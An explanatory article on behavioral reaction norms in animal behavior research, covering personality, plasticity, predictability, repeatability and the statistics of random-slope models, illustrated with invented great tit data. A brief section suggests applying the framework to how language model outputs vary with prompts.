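# Behavioral reaction norms: measuring personality, plasticity and predictability together, in animals and in language models

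## An individual's behavior as a line across environments

A behavioral reaction norm is a function that gives one individual's expected behavior at each value of some environmental variable, such as temperature, the number of predators or the density of neighbors. Behavioral ecologists usually draw it as a straight line, with the environmental variable, or environmental gradient, on the horizontal axis and the behavior on the vertical axis. Animals can differ in the height of their lines (personality), the steepness of their lines (plasticity), and how tightly their actual behavior clusters around their lines (predictability).

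Great tits, small songbirds that nest readily in boxes, make a good example, because fieldworkers can provoke them on purpose. They put a decoy of a rival bird at the nest and record what the resident does. In *The Female Perspective of Personality in a Wild Songbird*, wild females ranged from birds that spent much of the test on the decoy, attacking it, to birds that gave alarm calls from a distance. Now suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone tests two females, A and B, many times each over several years. In some years only one of the nest boxes around them has an occupant, in others three, five, seven or nine. The average number of attacks per test comes out like this:

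| Occupied boxes nearby | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird A | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Bird B | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

Researchers usually put the zero of the horizontal axis at the average environment, here five boxes, so that x counts boxes above or below five. A's intercept, its expected behavior at x = 0, is then 10 attacks, and B's is 8. The slope is the change in expected behavior per unit of x, which is half an attack per extra neighbor for A and one and a half for B. If these two birds were the whole population, the average line would have an intercept of 9 and a slope of 1. A would then deviate from the average by +1 in intercept and −0.5 in slope, and B by −1 and +0.5. Biologists call the intercept deviation I and the slope deviation S.

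Birds can also differ in how much their behavior varies between tests under the same conditions. Three tests of A at five boxes might give 9, 10 and 11 attacks, and three tests of B might give 3, 8 and 13. The averages are still 10 and 8, but A is more predictable, so an observer can learn a lot about A from a single visit and rather little about B.

Which bird is more aggressive depends on how many boxes are occupied. A is more aggressive with five, the two tie with seven, and B is more aggressive with nine. A biologist who worked only in a crowded wood would find B more aggressive, while one who worked only in a sparse wood would find the opposite. Averaging over all five densities favors A, but that average depends on which densities the researchers chose to test. The intercepts also depend on where the axis has its zero. Moving the zero from five boxes to nine gives B the higher intercept,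 though neither bird has changed. The slopes stay the same as long as the lines are straight. Biologists call such differences in how individuals respond to the same environmental change an individual-by-environment interaction.

Individuals' lines cross in some wild populations but hardly at all in others. *The adaptive value of density-dependent habitat specialization and social network centrality* reports lines fitted for 127 caribou in Newfoundland across a range of population densities. Most of the animals had stronger social ties at higher density, but some had weaker ones, and the order of the individuals changed with density. In *Nest defence behavioural reaction norms*, 104 female great tits hissed at an intruder between 0 and 43 times. Hissing rose over the nesting cycle, and the females differed strongly and stably in how much they hissed, but the data did not support differences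 in slope. Their ranking was therefore much the same throughout the cycle.

### Where the idea came from

The reaction norm was first used to describe physical traits. Peirson, in *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*, traces it to a 1909 paper by Woltereck, a German zoologist who studied the water flea *Daphnia*. Woltereck wanted to show that natural selection can act on continuous traits such as size, contrary to the view, popular after the rediscovery of Mendel's laws, that evolution moves in jumps. He borrowed a method from the botanist Wilhelm Johannsen, who had grown "pure lines" of beans and barley, each descended from a single self-fertilized plant. *Daphnia* reproduce asexually, so Woltereck could raise many animals of one genotype, give them different amounts of food, and plot their relative head height against the nutrient level. Each pure line produced a different curve.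 He called each graph a phenotypic curve and used *Reaktionsnorm* for the full range of forms a genotype could produce. Each curve shows part of that range.

Biologists now mostly use "reaction norm" more narrowly, for one trait over the range of environments in one study. Peirson also describes an alternative from 1985, when Sara Via and Russell Lande modeled the norm as a set of separate but correlated traits, one for each environment. For the birds, attacks in a sparse wood and attacks in a crowded wood become two traits, and the cross-environment correlation measures, across individuals, how closely expected behavior in one wood is related to expected behavior in the other. A low correlation is a reason to doubt that "aggressiveness" is a single trait.

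Woltereck's curve described a genotype, and to draw it he had to raise many clones in different conditions. Behavior, however, is a labile trait, meaning that the same individual can express it differently from one occasion to the next, so an observer can measure one animal across the whole range of conditions and draw a line for that animal.

For a long time, biologists studied separately whether some animals are consistently bolder, more aggressive or more exploratory than others, which they called animal personality, and how behavior changes with conditions. Dingemanse, Kazem and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioural reaction norms*, proposed treating an animal's average level of behavior and its responsiveness to the environment as complementary aspects of the same individual, and studying both with ideas from behavioral ecology and quantitative genetics (the statistics of inherited variation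 in continuous traits). It then became natural to compare animals by the whole function relating their behavior to the environment. Anyone who estimates the two birds' levels but ignores their slopes gets an answer that holds for one density, and may not know which one.

The 2010 proposal had two components, level and responsiveness. Scatter was added later, partly for a technical reason. The usual statistical tool, the mixed model (a regression that also estimates how much individuals differ), assumes that all individuals scatter equally around their lines, so it would assign A and B the same amount of noise. Estimating each bird's scatter takes a second equation. In *Unifying individual differences in personality, predictability, and plasticity*, O'Dea, Noble and Nakagawa (2021) take the term predictability from a 2015 paper by Cleasby, Nakagawa and Schielzeth and use it for how much an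 individual's behavior varies in a given environment.

### Repeatability

All of this requires repeated measurements. One test of one bird gives a number that mixes the bird's level, its response to that day's conditions and plain noise, and no analysis can pull them apart afterwards. With several tests of each of many birds, the total variance in the scores splits in two. Variance among individuals reflects how far the birds' averages lie from one another, and variance within individuals reflects how far each bird's scores lie from its own average. Repeatability, written R, is the share that lies among individuals:

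R = variance among individuals / (variance among individuals + variance within individuals)

R ranges from 0, when knowing which bird produced a score does not help predict the score, to 1, when the birds differ but each always does the same thing. It also equals the expected correlation between two scores from the same individual. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues point out in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation* that the measure comes from engineering. If a screw's width is fixed, all the variance among repeated measurements of it is measurement error. Animals change, so the variance within an individual also includes real responses to unrecorded conditions.

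*The repeatability of behaviour* (Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, 2009) collected 759 estimates of R from 114 studies of 98 species, excluding domesticated and zoo animals. The average was 0.37. The 95% confidence interval, 0.36 to 0.38, is probably too narrow, because the average study contributed between six and seven estimates and these can hardly all be independent. Removing the studies with the most estimates did not change the main patterns, however. Mating behavior, habitat selection and aggression were the most repeatable, and activity, mate preference and migration the least. Estimates vary widely. In *Active crocodiles are less sociable*, which draws on ten years of monitoring of 118 estuarine crocodiles, R was 0.37 for daily activity but 0.13 for sociability, while it reached 0.81 in the hissing great tits.

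The average of 0.37 shows that individual differences are real and common. The other 63% of the variance is within individuals, which O'Dea and colleagues read as evidence that residual variation drives most behavioral variation. But "residual" covers several things, and orderly responses to the environment can be among them. Suppose the person who tested A and B had never counted the occupied boxes. Across the five densities, B's expected score runs from 2 to 14, with a variance of 18, and A's runs from 8 to 12, with a variance of 2. All of that variance would be counted as within-individual, and B would look erratic when much of its variation is an orderly response to neighbors. Bell and colleagues note that a behavior can change with the environment and still be repeatable if all individuals change alike, and that repeatability is especially sensitive to individuals responding differently.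 When the lines have different slopes, there is no single R to report, because the distance between them depends on x. A and B differ by six attacks with one occupied box and by none with seven.

Repeatability can also be overestimated. Bell and colleagues expected it to be lower in the field than in the laboratory, because outdoor conditions vary more, but they found it higher. One possible reason is that a wild animal often stays in the same surroundings from test to test. A bird that holds the same crowded territory all season will score high every time, partly because of the territory. Nakagawa and colleagues describe this problem for measurements taken close together in time, when outside influences differ more among individuals than within them and so raise R. Bell and colleagues did find higher repeatability at short intervals, after they excluded two very large studies that had shifted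 the result in the other direction.

### What "personality" means

Researchers define "personality" in different ways. Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä, in *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research*, surveyed 430 researchers and reviewed 88 articles that estimated repeatability. When asked what animal personality represents biologically, 47% of the researchers chose individual differences in average behavior, and another 39% chose those differences combined with "limited phenotypic plasticity". Bird B has an average level of behavior but is very plastic, so it is doubtful whether that level counts as personality under the second definition.

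Similar confusion surrounds repeatability. In the survey, 69% took it as an estimate of individual consistency or predictability, but repeatability (R) is the ratio of the variance among individuals to the total variance. A population with a variance of 4 among individuals and 4 within them has an R of 0.5, and so does a population with 40 and 40, although each individual's behavior varies far more in the second. When Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues asked what follows if one group has a higher repeatability than another, only a third of the respondents picked the answer that nothing follows about plasticity or about average differences taken separately. Saying more requires the two variances themselves, which only 27 of the 88 articles reported. Of the respondents who had published on animal personality, 31% said they had at some point used a single measurement per individual. Some respondents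 defended this for behaviors already known to be repeatable, but the defense works only if R is 1.

The statistical definition of personality is the one that works for reaction norms. A population shows personality in a behavior when individuals differ in their expected behavior, and an individual's personality is its intercept, the height of its line at a stated environment. The definition does not require that the animal be inflexible, that its behavior be inherited, or that it have anything like a human character. It also excludes correlations between different behaviors, such as a tendency for bold animals to be aggressive, which biologists call behavioral syndromes.

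### The same question about language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text. It writes by assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text, picking one, and repeating. The prompt is the text it starts from, and a system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer or operator places ahead of whatever the user types. The sampling temperature sets how freely the program picks less probable pieces. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one and repeated runs look alike, while at higher settings they diverge. People ascribe traits such as agreeableness or caution to these models, but the output can shift when the prompt does. This prompt sensitivity might resemble B's slope, an orderly response to something graded and meaningful, or B's scatter, with equivalent wordings producing different answers for no good reason. The question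 is whether separating the two clarifies what a trait of a language model is.

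## Choosing the individuals, the behavior and the environmental gradient

To estimate slopes, researchers need to observe every individual across a range of the environmental variable. If half the birds only ever have one or two occupied boxes around them, researchers can't tell how those birds would respond to nine. The range should also be wide, because over a narrow one the noise in the behavior swamps the change that the slope measures. Halving the spread of the variable quadruples the error variance of each individual's estimated slope, and offsetting that would take four times as many tests.

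One unit of x should mean the same thing along the whole axis. Suppose birds respond to proportional change, so that going from one occupied box to two matters as much as going from four to eight. Attacks plotted against the number of boxes will then follow a curve that flattens. If one bird is tested at one to three boxes and an identical bird at seven to nine, they will get different slopes, and the researcher will report an individual-by-environment interaction that does not exist. Plotting attacks against the logarithm of the number of boxes would fix this. The problem can be spotted when the points lie on one side of the fitted line in the middle of the range and on the other side at both ends. Two conditions can never show a curve, and *Quantifying individual variation in reaction norms* (van de Pol, 2012) gives this as one reason for testing individuals more than twice.

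### Gradients that researchers set and gradients that animals choose

In an experiment, the researcher chooses which values of x each individual experiences and can give every individual the same set, as when someone writes the prompts for a language model. Animals then cannot choose their own conditions, but the setting is somewhat less realistic. Hertel, Niemelä and colleagues (2020), in *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data*, warn that behavior during capture, handling or a test in an unfamiliar place may not match behavior in the wild, and that such tests are often impractical with large or endangered species.

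Natural gradients avoid these problems but bring another, because animals may settle in places that suit their behavior. Imagine two woods, each with a bird C that lives among one to three occupied boxes and a bird D that lives among seven to nine. The researcher tests each bird three times and counts attacks (the numbers are again invented):

| | C at 1, 2 and 3 boxes | D at 7, 8 and 9 boxes |
|---|---|---|
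| First wood | 6, 6, 6 | 12, 12, 12 |
| Second wood | 5, 6, 7 | 11, 12, 13 |

In the first wood, neither bird responds to its neighbors. D is more aggressive than C, and perhaps took the crowded spot for that reason. In the second wood, the birds are identical, and both add one attack per extra neighbor. In both woods, C averages 6 attacks and D averages 12, and a single line through all six points rises by about one attack per box (0.93 in the first, exactly 1 in the second). A researcher who fits that line will wrongly conclude that the birds in the first wood are plastic, while one who ignores density will wrongly conclude that the birds in the second have different personalities.

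The remedy is to split x in two. Each test gets the bird's own average density, x̄, and the deviation of that day's density from it, x − x̄. For C the average is 2 and the deviations are −1, 0 and +1; for D the average is 8 and the deviations are the same. The regression then has two slopes:

expected behavior = b₀ + b_B · x̄ + b_W · (x − x̄)

The within-individual slope b_W is 0 in the first wood and 1 in the second, both of which are correct. The between-individual slope b_B, which compares the birds' averages, is 1 in both woods. When the two slopes agree, as in the second wood, density alone accounts for the difference between the birds. A disagreement means there is another cause, such as aggressive birds settling in crowded places.

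Biologists call this within-subject centering. But if the researcher keeps only the deviations, each bird's intercept becomes its behavior at its own usual density, so the identical birds of the second wood get intercepts of 6 and 12. To compare them fairly, the researcher has to extend both lines to a common density, such as five boxes, where both give 9 attacks. Neither bird was tested at five boxes, so the comparison assumes that the lines stay straight that far.

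Hertel and colleagues suggest recording conditions at the time and place of each observation and including them, or the identity of the territory, in the model. They also suggest checking whether animals that live close together behave alike, since that can indicate an unmeasured environmental variable.

### Which individuals, and which behavior

Mixing individuals of different ages can also produce false differences in slope. If birds respond less to density as they age, those that enter the study when older will have flatter lines, even though every bird goes through the same change. Van de Pol therefore recommends accounting for age, body size and social status, and Hertel and colleagues note that researchers can also restrict the study to one class of animals, such as adult females. Age is sometimes the gradient itself, as in the worked example by O'Dea and colleagues, who say they would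 have preferred an environmental gradient, but nobody had collected their data to study plasticity.

The measured behavior has to reflect the trait the researcher wants to study, and a single measure may not do so. One study in *Multi-level variation in labile characters*, a doctoral thesis on great tits (Araya Ajoy, 2015), presented territorial males with a dummy rival and recorded their calls, their songs, how closely they approached and whether they attacked. Males that came closer also called and attacked more, but they sang less. A researcher who counted only songs and took more song to mean more aggression would have ranked the males in the wrong order. Males' aggressiveness during egg-laying correlated with their aggressiveness during incubation at 0.59 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.78), so their order partly changed between the two stages. Activity in an unfamiliar room, which some researchers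 take as a sign of general risk-taking, did not correlate significantly with any of the four behaviors.

### Where to put zero

Moving zero changes the intercepts, and so changes what "personality" refers to. With zero at seven boxes, where the lines of birds A and B cross, a researcher would report no difference in personality. If x is the raw number of boxes, zero means an empty wood, where the lines predict 7.5 attacks for A and 0.5 for B. That gap is the largest of all, but nobody tested either bird in an empty wood.

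Moving zero also changes the relation between intercept and slope. Bird B has the steeper slope, and its intercept is the lower one when zero is at five boxes but the higher one when zero is at nine. Moving zero could therefore reverse a report that "less aggressive birds are more plastic", so such a report means little unless it states where zero is.

O'Dea and colleagues and Araya Ajoy center x on its average, which is a sensible default, but the average depends on which conditions the researchers sampled. If one team studies a species in a sparse wood and another studies it in a crowded one, their zeros will be at different densities, and comparing their intercepts requires shifting both to the same density. For an experiment with two conditions, Araya Ajoy codes them as −0.5 and +0.5, which puts the intercept halfway between them. Coding them as 0 and 1 makes the intercept the behavior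 in the first condition, which is reasonable when that condition is a natural baseline, such as no predator, and the researcher says so.

### How many individuals, and how many tests of each

Advice on sample size comes mostly from simulations. Researchers repeatedly simulate data from a population with known variances, fit a random-slope model (one that gives each individual its own intercept and slope) and check how often it recovers the known values. Using such simulations, Martin, Nussey and colleagues concluded in *Measuring individual differences in reaction norms* (2011) that evaluating slope variance takes more than 200 observations in total. For a given total, statistical power, the chance of detecting real differences, was highest with about half as many individuals as tests per individual, such as 10 birds tested 20 times each for 200 observations.

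Van de Pol repeated the exercise with 5,000 simulated data sets for each design and found the same optimum for power. He also checked how close the estimates came to the true values, and there the small number of birds was a problem. With ten or fewer individuals, the estimated variances in both intercept and slope were too low, however many observations there were in total. A design with 10 birds and 20 tests each is therefore good for detecting that slopes differ but poor for estimating how much. His simulations gave these minimum requirements:

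| Aim | Sampling needed |
|---|---|
| Power of at least 0.8 to detect differences in intercept and in slope | 300 observations, with 0.2 to 3 individuals per repeat |
| Less than 10% bias in the two variances | 10 to 20 individuals |
| Less than 10% bias in the intercept–slope correlation | 10 individuals and 300 observations |
| Correlation within 0.1 of its true value half the time | 40 individuals and 1,000 observations, with at least as many individuals as repeats |

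He uses the last row as his general rule, because a design that gives a good estimate of the correlation also gives good estimates of everything else. Forty individuals tested 25 times each would just meet it, and 100 tested 10 times each is one of the designs he recommends. He calls his simulations a best case. Counts, such as attacks per test, and yes-or-no outcomes contain less information than continuous measurements, so they need more data.

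Estimating slope variance takes more data than estimating intercept variance, partly because individuals usually differ less in slope than in intercept. In van de Pol's main scenario the intercepts have a variance of 0.2, the slopes 0.1 and the scatter 0.8, and x has a standard deviation of 1. Ten tests of one bird estimate its intercept and its slope with an error variance of roughly 0.8/10 = 0.08 each. The true variance is therefore about 2.5 times the error variance for intercepts, but only about 1.25 times for slopes. If the conditions each bird meets have half that standard deviation, the error variance of the slope rises to about 0.32, three times the true slope variance, while that of the intercept hardly changes.

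How many tests each individual needs also depends on whether all individuals meet the same conditions. When they do, van de Pol found that testing everyone twice, the simplest design, fails. Two tests give three quantities (the variance among individuals in each test and the covariance between the tests), but the model has four unknowns: the intercept variance, the slope variance, their covariance and the scatter. Many different answers therefore fit equally well, and adding individuals does not help. Three or four tests each are enough only with many individuals, and with five or more the problem disappears. It also disappears with two tests each if individuals meet different conditions, for instance if some are present in the first and second years and others in the second and third.

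Researchers should keep individuals with few observations, although many have discarded them. Martin and colleagues found that dropping these individuals reduces statistical power. A bird tested once gives no direct information about slopes, but it helps to estimate the other quantities.

Van de Pol also compiled 38 published analyses that had tested for differences in slope. The 15 that found none had a median of 250 observations, and the 23 that found some had a median of 649. Of the 25 analyses of behavior, 23 had fewer than 1,000 observations. So a small study that finds no differences in slope is weak evidence that the animals respond alike. How researchers treated uneven scatter also explains some of the conflicting results, even between studies of the same population, according to *Quantifying individual variation in reaction norms: mind the residual* (2019).

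When a behavior occurs once a year, a species' lifespan can limit the number of repeats per animal. Suppose researchers follow a population of 100 animals for ten years, replacing each one that dies, and so collect 1,000 observations. If 90% of the animals survive each year, van de Pol's formulas give 190 individuals with about five observations each. If 50% survive, they give 550 individuals with fewer than two each. He estimates that the short-lived species needs at least 1,500 observations for results of the same quality. In his simulations, even strong selective mortality, as when bold animals die sooner, changed no variance by more than 2%, though he did not simulate selection that acts directly on slopes.

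### Order and time

Animals get used to tests, so if a researcher shows every bird the decoy first in a sparse setting and then in steadily more crowded ones, a bird that is losing interest will appear to become less aggressive as density rises. If some birds lose interest faster than others, those differences will look like differences in plasticity. Giving each individual the conditions in a different random order removes the systematic link between test number and density, and the researcher can then include test number in the model as a second variable. Repeating the first condition at the end is a useful check, since x is the same in both tests and cannot explain any change between them.

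Some natural gradients have a fixed order. Female great tits always lay before they incubate, and the males in Araya Ajoy's study called more, sang less, approached closer and attacked more often during laying than during incubation. Calls also declined from one test to the next within each stage, so some of the drop in calling between stages could be habituation. He found no such decline in the other three behaviors, so habituation is a poor explanation for their change.

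An animal's behavior today resembles its behavior yesterday more than its behavior three weeks ago, so testing at short intervals can inflate repeatability, and a large sample contains less information than its size suggests. Hertel and colleagues divided the satellite tracks of 35 African elephants into weeks, which gave 54 to 245 measurements per animal, but successive weeks are not fully independent.

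Araya Ajoy, together with Kim Mathot and Niels Dingemanse, proposed a design that measures how long individual differences last. Each animal goes through the gradient more than once, for example every year, and each pass is called a series. A series needs at least three tests, spread over three conditions, or two tests in each of two conditions, and each animal needs at least two series. The variance in the average environment then splits into three parts: L, lasting differences among individuals; Y, differences among series of the same individual; and E, scatter within a series. There are two repeatabilities:

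short-term R = (L + Y) / (L + Y + E)

long-term R = L / (L + Y + E)

If a bird was aggressive all last spring because it was well fed, but is not aggressive this spring, it adds to the short-term figure but not to the long-term one.

The variance in slope can be split the same way. The repeatability of the slope is the lasting variance in slope among individuals, divided by that variance plus the variance in slope among series of the same individual. Scatter is left out because it has different units. A value near 1 means a bird that responds strongly to neighbors this year will also do so next year, so its slope is as much a trait as its intercept. A value near 0 means birds differ in slope within any one year, but the differences do not last.

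To demonstrate the method, Araya Ajoy simulated 120 squid that release ink when predators are near. Each squid was tested at four ages, twice at low risk and twice at high risk each time, for 1,920 observations. He gave equal variance to lasting differences among individuals (L), differences among series from the same individual (Y) and residual variation (E). The model recovered a short-term repeatability of 0.67 and a long-term repeatability of 0.32. The slope repeatability was 0.53, close to the true value of 0.5. When he left the individual level out of the model, the variance in slope among series was 0.40, about twice the lasting variance among individuals of 0.21. With only one series per squid, a researcher could not separate lasting differences in slope from differences between series, and would report both as individual differences in plasticity.

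In the simulation, the average squid responds less to risk as it ages. When Araya Ajoy left this out of the model, the slope repeatability fell to 0.39, because the shared change with age counted as instability in each squid. A low slope repeatability can therefore mean that individuals have no lasting slope, or that an unrecorded second variable changed between series.

He argues that the repeatabilities of slope and intercept can both be compared across studies, because the units of x cancel out of the ratio. This is right for slopes. The repeatability of intercepts is also unaffected by a change of units, but it can change when the zero of x moves, because that can alter the lasting variance and the series variance by different proportions. This could not show up in the squid example, because he gave the two levels identical variances and covariances.

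Separating lasting slopes from temporary ones takes a lot of data. In simulations with two conditions, Araya Ajoy found that about 400 observations on more than 10 individuals kept the bias in most estimates to around 10%. Reliable estimates of intercept–slope correlations among individuals took about 1,000 observations on more than 20 individuals. Even with 2,000 observations on more than 50 individuals, the covariance between lasting intercepts and lasting slopes, which was the least precise estimate, could be off by more than half its true value.

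## Fitting and reading individual intercepts and slopes

The random-slope model describes each test of each individual with one equation:

y = (b₀ + I) + (b₁ + S)x + e

Here y is the behavior in one test and x is the environment during that test. The average line has intercept b₀ and slope b₁, and I and S are one individual's deviations from that intercept and slope. Bird A's line is 10 + 0.5x, so its predicted number of attacks is 11 when two more boxes than average are occupied. The last term, e, is the difference between the observed and predicted behavior in that test.

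The model treats each individual's I and S as a draw from a joint normal distribution and estimates the variance of the intercepts (V_I), the variance of the slopes (V_S) and their covariance (C). A positive C means that individuals with high intercepts tend to have above-average slopes. The scatter e comes from a separate normal distribution with variance V_e. In the standard model, this variance is the same for every individual and every environment. The model has six unknowns however many individuals are measured: b₀, b₁, V_I, V_S, C and V_e.

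The model then predicts values for individual birds, using data from the rest of the population as well as each bird's own scores. Suppose V_I and V_e are both 1, and a bird scores on average 2 points above the population in four tests at x = 0. The model predicts an I of 1.6 for this bird. If the bird had the same score from a single test, the model would predict only 1, because one high score is more likely to be luck than a high average over four tests. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage toward the population mean.

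To test whether slopes differ, researchers fit the model with and without S and compare how probable the data are under each version. This likelihood-ratio test has two degrees of freedom because leaving out S removes both V_S and C. Ramakers, Visser and Gienapp (2019) note in *Quantifying individual variation in reaction norms: mind the residual* that the test can be conservative for variances, so it may miss real differences.

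### How differences among individuals change along the gradient

At a given x, an individual lies I + Sx above or below the average line. The variance of that sum is the variance among individuals in that environment:

variance among individuals at x = V_I + 2xC + x²V_S

The covariance between individuals' expected behavior in two environments, x₁ and x₂, follows in the same way from I + Sx₁ and I + Sx₂:

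covariance between x₁ and x₂ = V_I + (x₁ + x₂)C + x₁x₂V_S

Dividing this covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives the cross-environment correlation. *Context-dependent trait covariances* (Mitchell and Houslay, 2020) gives these formulas for behavioral ecologists, who often estimate V_I, V_S and C but seldom calculate what they imply at particular values of x.

Take an invented population with V_I = 1, V_S = 0.25, C = −0.2 and V_e = 1, in an environment that runs from −2 to 2:

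| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance among individuals | 2.80 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| Repeatability | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with behavior at x = −2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0 |

Individuals differ most at x = −2 and least near x = 0.8, and their lines spread out again beyond that. Repeatability is reasonably high at every x, but the correlation between x = −2 and x = 2 is zero, because the covariance is 1 + 0 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. Differences in intercept put the same individuals high at both ends, which with these numbers is cancelled by differences in slope that put individuals who are high at one end low at the other.

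This makes it hard to describe each animal's personality with one score. If a researcher tests only at x = −2, repeatability is 0.74 and the score reflects something stable, but it does not predict which animals will be aggressive at x = 2. Averaging over all five environments estimates the intercept, but even perfectly known intercepts would account for 70% of the variance among individuals at x = −2 and 30% at x = 2.

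A single repeatability doesn't help either. If a researcher tests every individual once at each of the five values and fits a model with individual intercepts but one common slope, the expected repeatability is about 0.35. That is lower than the repeatability in any of the five environments, because the differences in slope end up in the within-individual variance. It is the average correlation between two tests of the same individual in different environments, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the correlations range from 0.98 down to 0 (before test-to-test scatter).

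The cross-environment correlation r also gives the probability that a randomly chosen pair of individuals changes order between two environments, which is arccos(r)/π if intercepts and slopes are normally distributed. So 18% of pairs change order between x = −2 and x = 0, 32% between x = 0 and x = 2, and 50% between x = −2 and x = 2, as they would if the order were random. Brommer (2013), in *Variation in plasticity of personality traits*, applied the formulas to 16 estimates from nine published studies. The behaviors had decent repeatability within each environment, but the cross-environment correlation was below 0.4 in half of the cases. At a correlation of 0.4, 37% of pairs change order.

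Repeatability also depends on what the researcher counts as total variance. Suppose all birds have the same slope of one attack per extra box, V_I and V_e are both 1, and x takes the five values equally often. The shared response to density adds a variance of 2. Leaving it out gives a repeatability of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which Nakagawa and colleagues call adjusted, and including it gives 1/(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.25, which they call unadjusted. They recommend the adjusted figure when the excluded variance is an artifact, such as a difference between two laboratories, and the unadjusted one when it comes from a real influence such as temperature. Standard software reports only the variances of the random effects, so many published figures are adjusted by accident.

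### The correlation between intercept and slope

Dividing C by √(V_I × V_S) gives the intercept–slope correlation, which is −0.2/(1 × 0.5) = −0.4 in the invented population. As birds A and B showed, its sign depends on where zero is. If the researcher moves zero to another environment, x₀, the covariance becomes

C + V_S × x₀

and the correlation changes with it. With zero at −2 it is −0.84, at 0.8 it is 0, and at 2 it is +0.55.

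Theorists have offered reasons to expect either a positive or a negative correlation between intercept and slope. O'Dea and colleagues mention a prediction by Dubois that proactive animals should respond less adaptively to their surroundings, because being proactive leaves them less able to assess conditions accurately. They also describe a "rich get richer" account, in which animals with more resources can be both proactive and plastic. To test either idea, researchers must specify the environment in which they compare animals' proactivity, and sometimes the biology determines the choice. Mitchell and Houslay give the example of repeatedly presenting an animal with an unfamiliar object. The first trial is probably the best measure of boldness, since the object is no longer unfamiliar afterwards, so the trial variable should be zero at the first trial rather than at the average one.

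Another summary is the environment in which individuals differ least, which lies at x = −C/V_S, or 0.8 in the example. Moving zero changes this value of x but not the conditions it refers to. If this environment is inside the tested range, the individual lines converge and then spread out again as x rises, and if it is well below the range, they only spread out. Plotting the lines gives the same information, and O'Dea and colleagues recommend doing so before interpreting any correlation with slopes.

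### Signed slopes and the size of slopes

S is the difference between an individual's slope and the average slope, b₁. The strength of the individual's response is the absolute value of its own slope, |b₁ + S|. An individual with an S of −1 doesn't respond to the environment if the average slope is 1, because its own slope is zero. If the average slope is zero, its own slope is −1, and it responds as strongly as an individual with an S of +1, but in the opposite direction.

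Suppose three birds have intercepts of 8, 10 and 12 and slope deviations of −1, 0 and +1. The correlation between I and S is +1 whatever the average slope is. If the average slope is 0, the birds' actual slopes are −1, 0 and +1. The birds with the lowest and highest intercepts are then equally plastic, the middle bird is not plastic at all, and intercept is uncorrelated with the size of the slope. If the average slope is 2, the slopes are 1, 2 and 3, and the most aggressive bird is the most plastic. If the average slope is −2, the slopes are −3, −2 and −1, and the most aggressive bird is the least plastic.

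O'Dea and colleagues call these patterns a full fan, a positive fan and a negative fan. The birds above fan out, meaning that their lines spread apart as x rises. Lines can also fan in, which reverses every sign:

| Pattern | Intercept with signed slope, fanning out | Intercept with size of slope, fanning out | Intercept with signed slope, fanning in | Intercept with size of slope, fanning in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
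| Full fan: some rise, some fall | positive | zero | negative | zero |
| Positive fan: all rise or stay level | positive | positive | negative | negative |
| Negative fan: all fall or stay level | positive | negative | negative | positive |

The usual software reports only the correlation with signed slopes. To get the correlation with absolute slopes, O'Dea and colleagues use Bayesian fitting, which produces thousands of plausible sets of values for all the unknowns. They calculate |b₁ + S| for every individual in every set, so the correlation reflects the uncertainty about the slopes.

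Whether a researcher needs the signed slope or only its size depends on the question. If the question is how well animals keep their body functions steady under heat stress, the size is relevant, since a change in either direction is a failure. Mitchell and Houslay accept size as a sensible measure for learning too, but object to its general use. When some animals raise their activity in response to a predator and others lower it, an animal with a flat line may have a response close to the average. Researchers who rank animals by the size of their slopes will describe that animal as having limited plasticity, although nothing shows that it was unable to change. This objection is strongest for a full fan. In a positive fan, where every animal responds in the same direction, a flat line is a weak response.

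### Leaving out slopes, and assuming even scatter

Many researchers who are interested only in the average slope b₁ fit a model with individual intercepts but one common slope. *Conclusions beyond support* (Schielzeth and Forstmeier, 2008) showed that this is a mistake if individuals' slopes differ. Further tests of the same bird improve the estimate of that bird's slope but reveal little about the slopes of other birds, yet the common-slope model treats every test as independent evidence about the whole population.

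Suppose a researcher tests ten individuals from the invented population once at each of the five values of x. The true standard error of the average slope is 0.19, but the common-slope model reports about 0.13. Testing the same individuals four times at each value lowers the true standard error only to 0.17 but the reported one to 0.06, so the extra data make the estimate look much more precise than it is.

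Schielzeth and Forstmeier simulated 30 individuals, split between two treatments, whose slopes varied around zero. Neither treatment had any effect, so a test at the 5% level should find a significant trend, or a difference in trend between treatments, in 5% of the simulations. For models with a common slope, this false-positive rate averaged 23% in one set of simulations and about 10% in another with a different number of measurements per individual. For models with random slopes, it was about 5% in both.

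They repeated the exercise on real eggs from 30 pairs of zebra finches. Eggs get larger over the laying sequence, and females differ in how much. The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to two fictional treatments 10,000 times. The common-slope model produced a false treatment effect on the trend in egg size in 8.5% to 35% of the runs, depending on which of four clutches they used. For yolk color the range was 11% to 41%. Adding random slopes brought all these rates close to 5%. The common-slope model was also too conservative when testing for differences in average level between the treatments.

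Their survey of papers on maternal effects in birds found 18 that used mixed models, only two of which explicitly dealt with the problem. Ten years later, *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* (2018) still described random slopes as uncommon in the field.

Researchers who include random slopes can make a different mistake by assuming that scatter is equal in all environments. If all birds have the same slope but behave more erratically in crowded woods, their scores spread out as density rises. A model with constant scatter can reproduce this only by letting the lines fan out, so it estimates differences in slope that don't exist. Ramakers and colleagues simulated 500 individuals whose slopes were nearly identical, with scatter that changed along the gradient. When the scatter depended strongly on the environment, models with constant scatter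 found significant slope differences in well over 20% of the simulations, even with five observations per individual. Letting the residual variance differ between groups of similar environments mostly removed these false positives.

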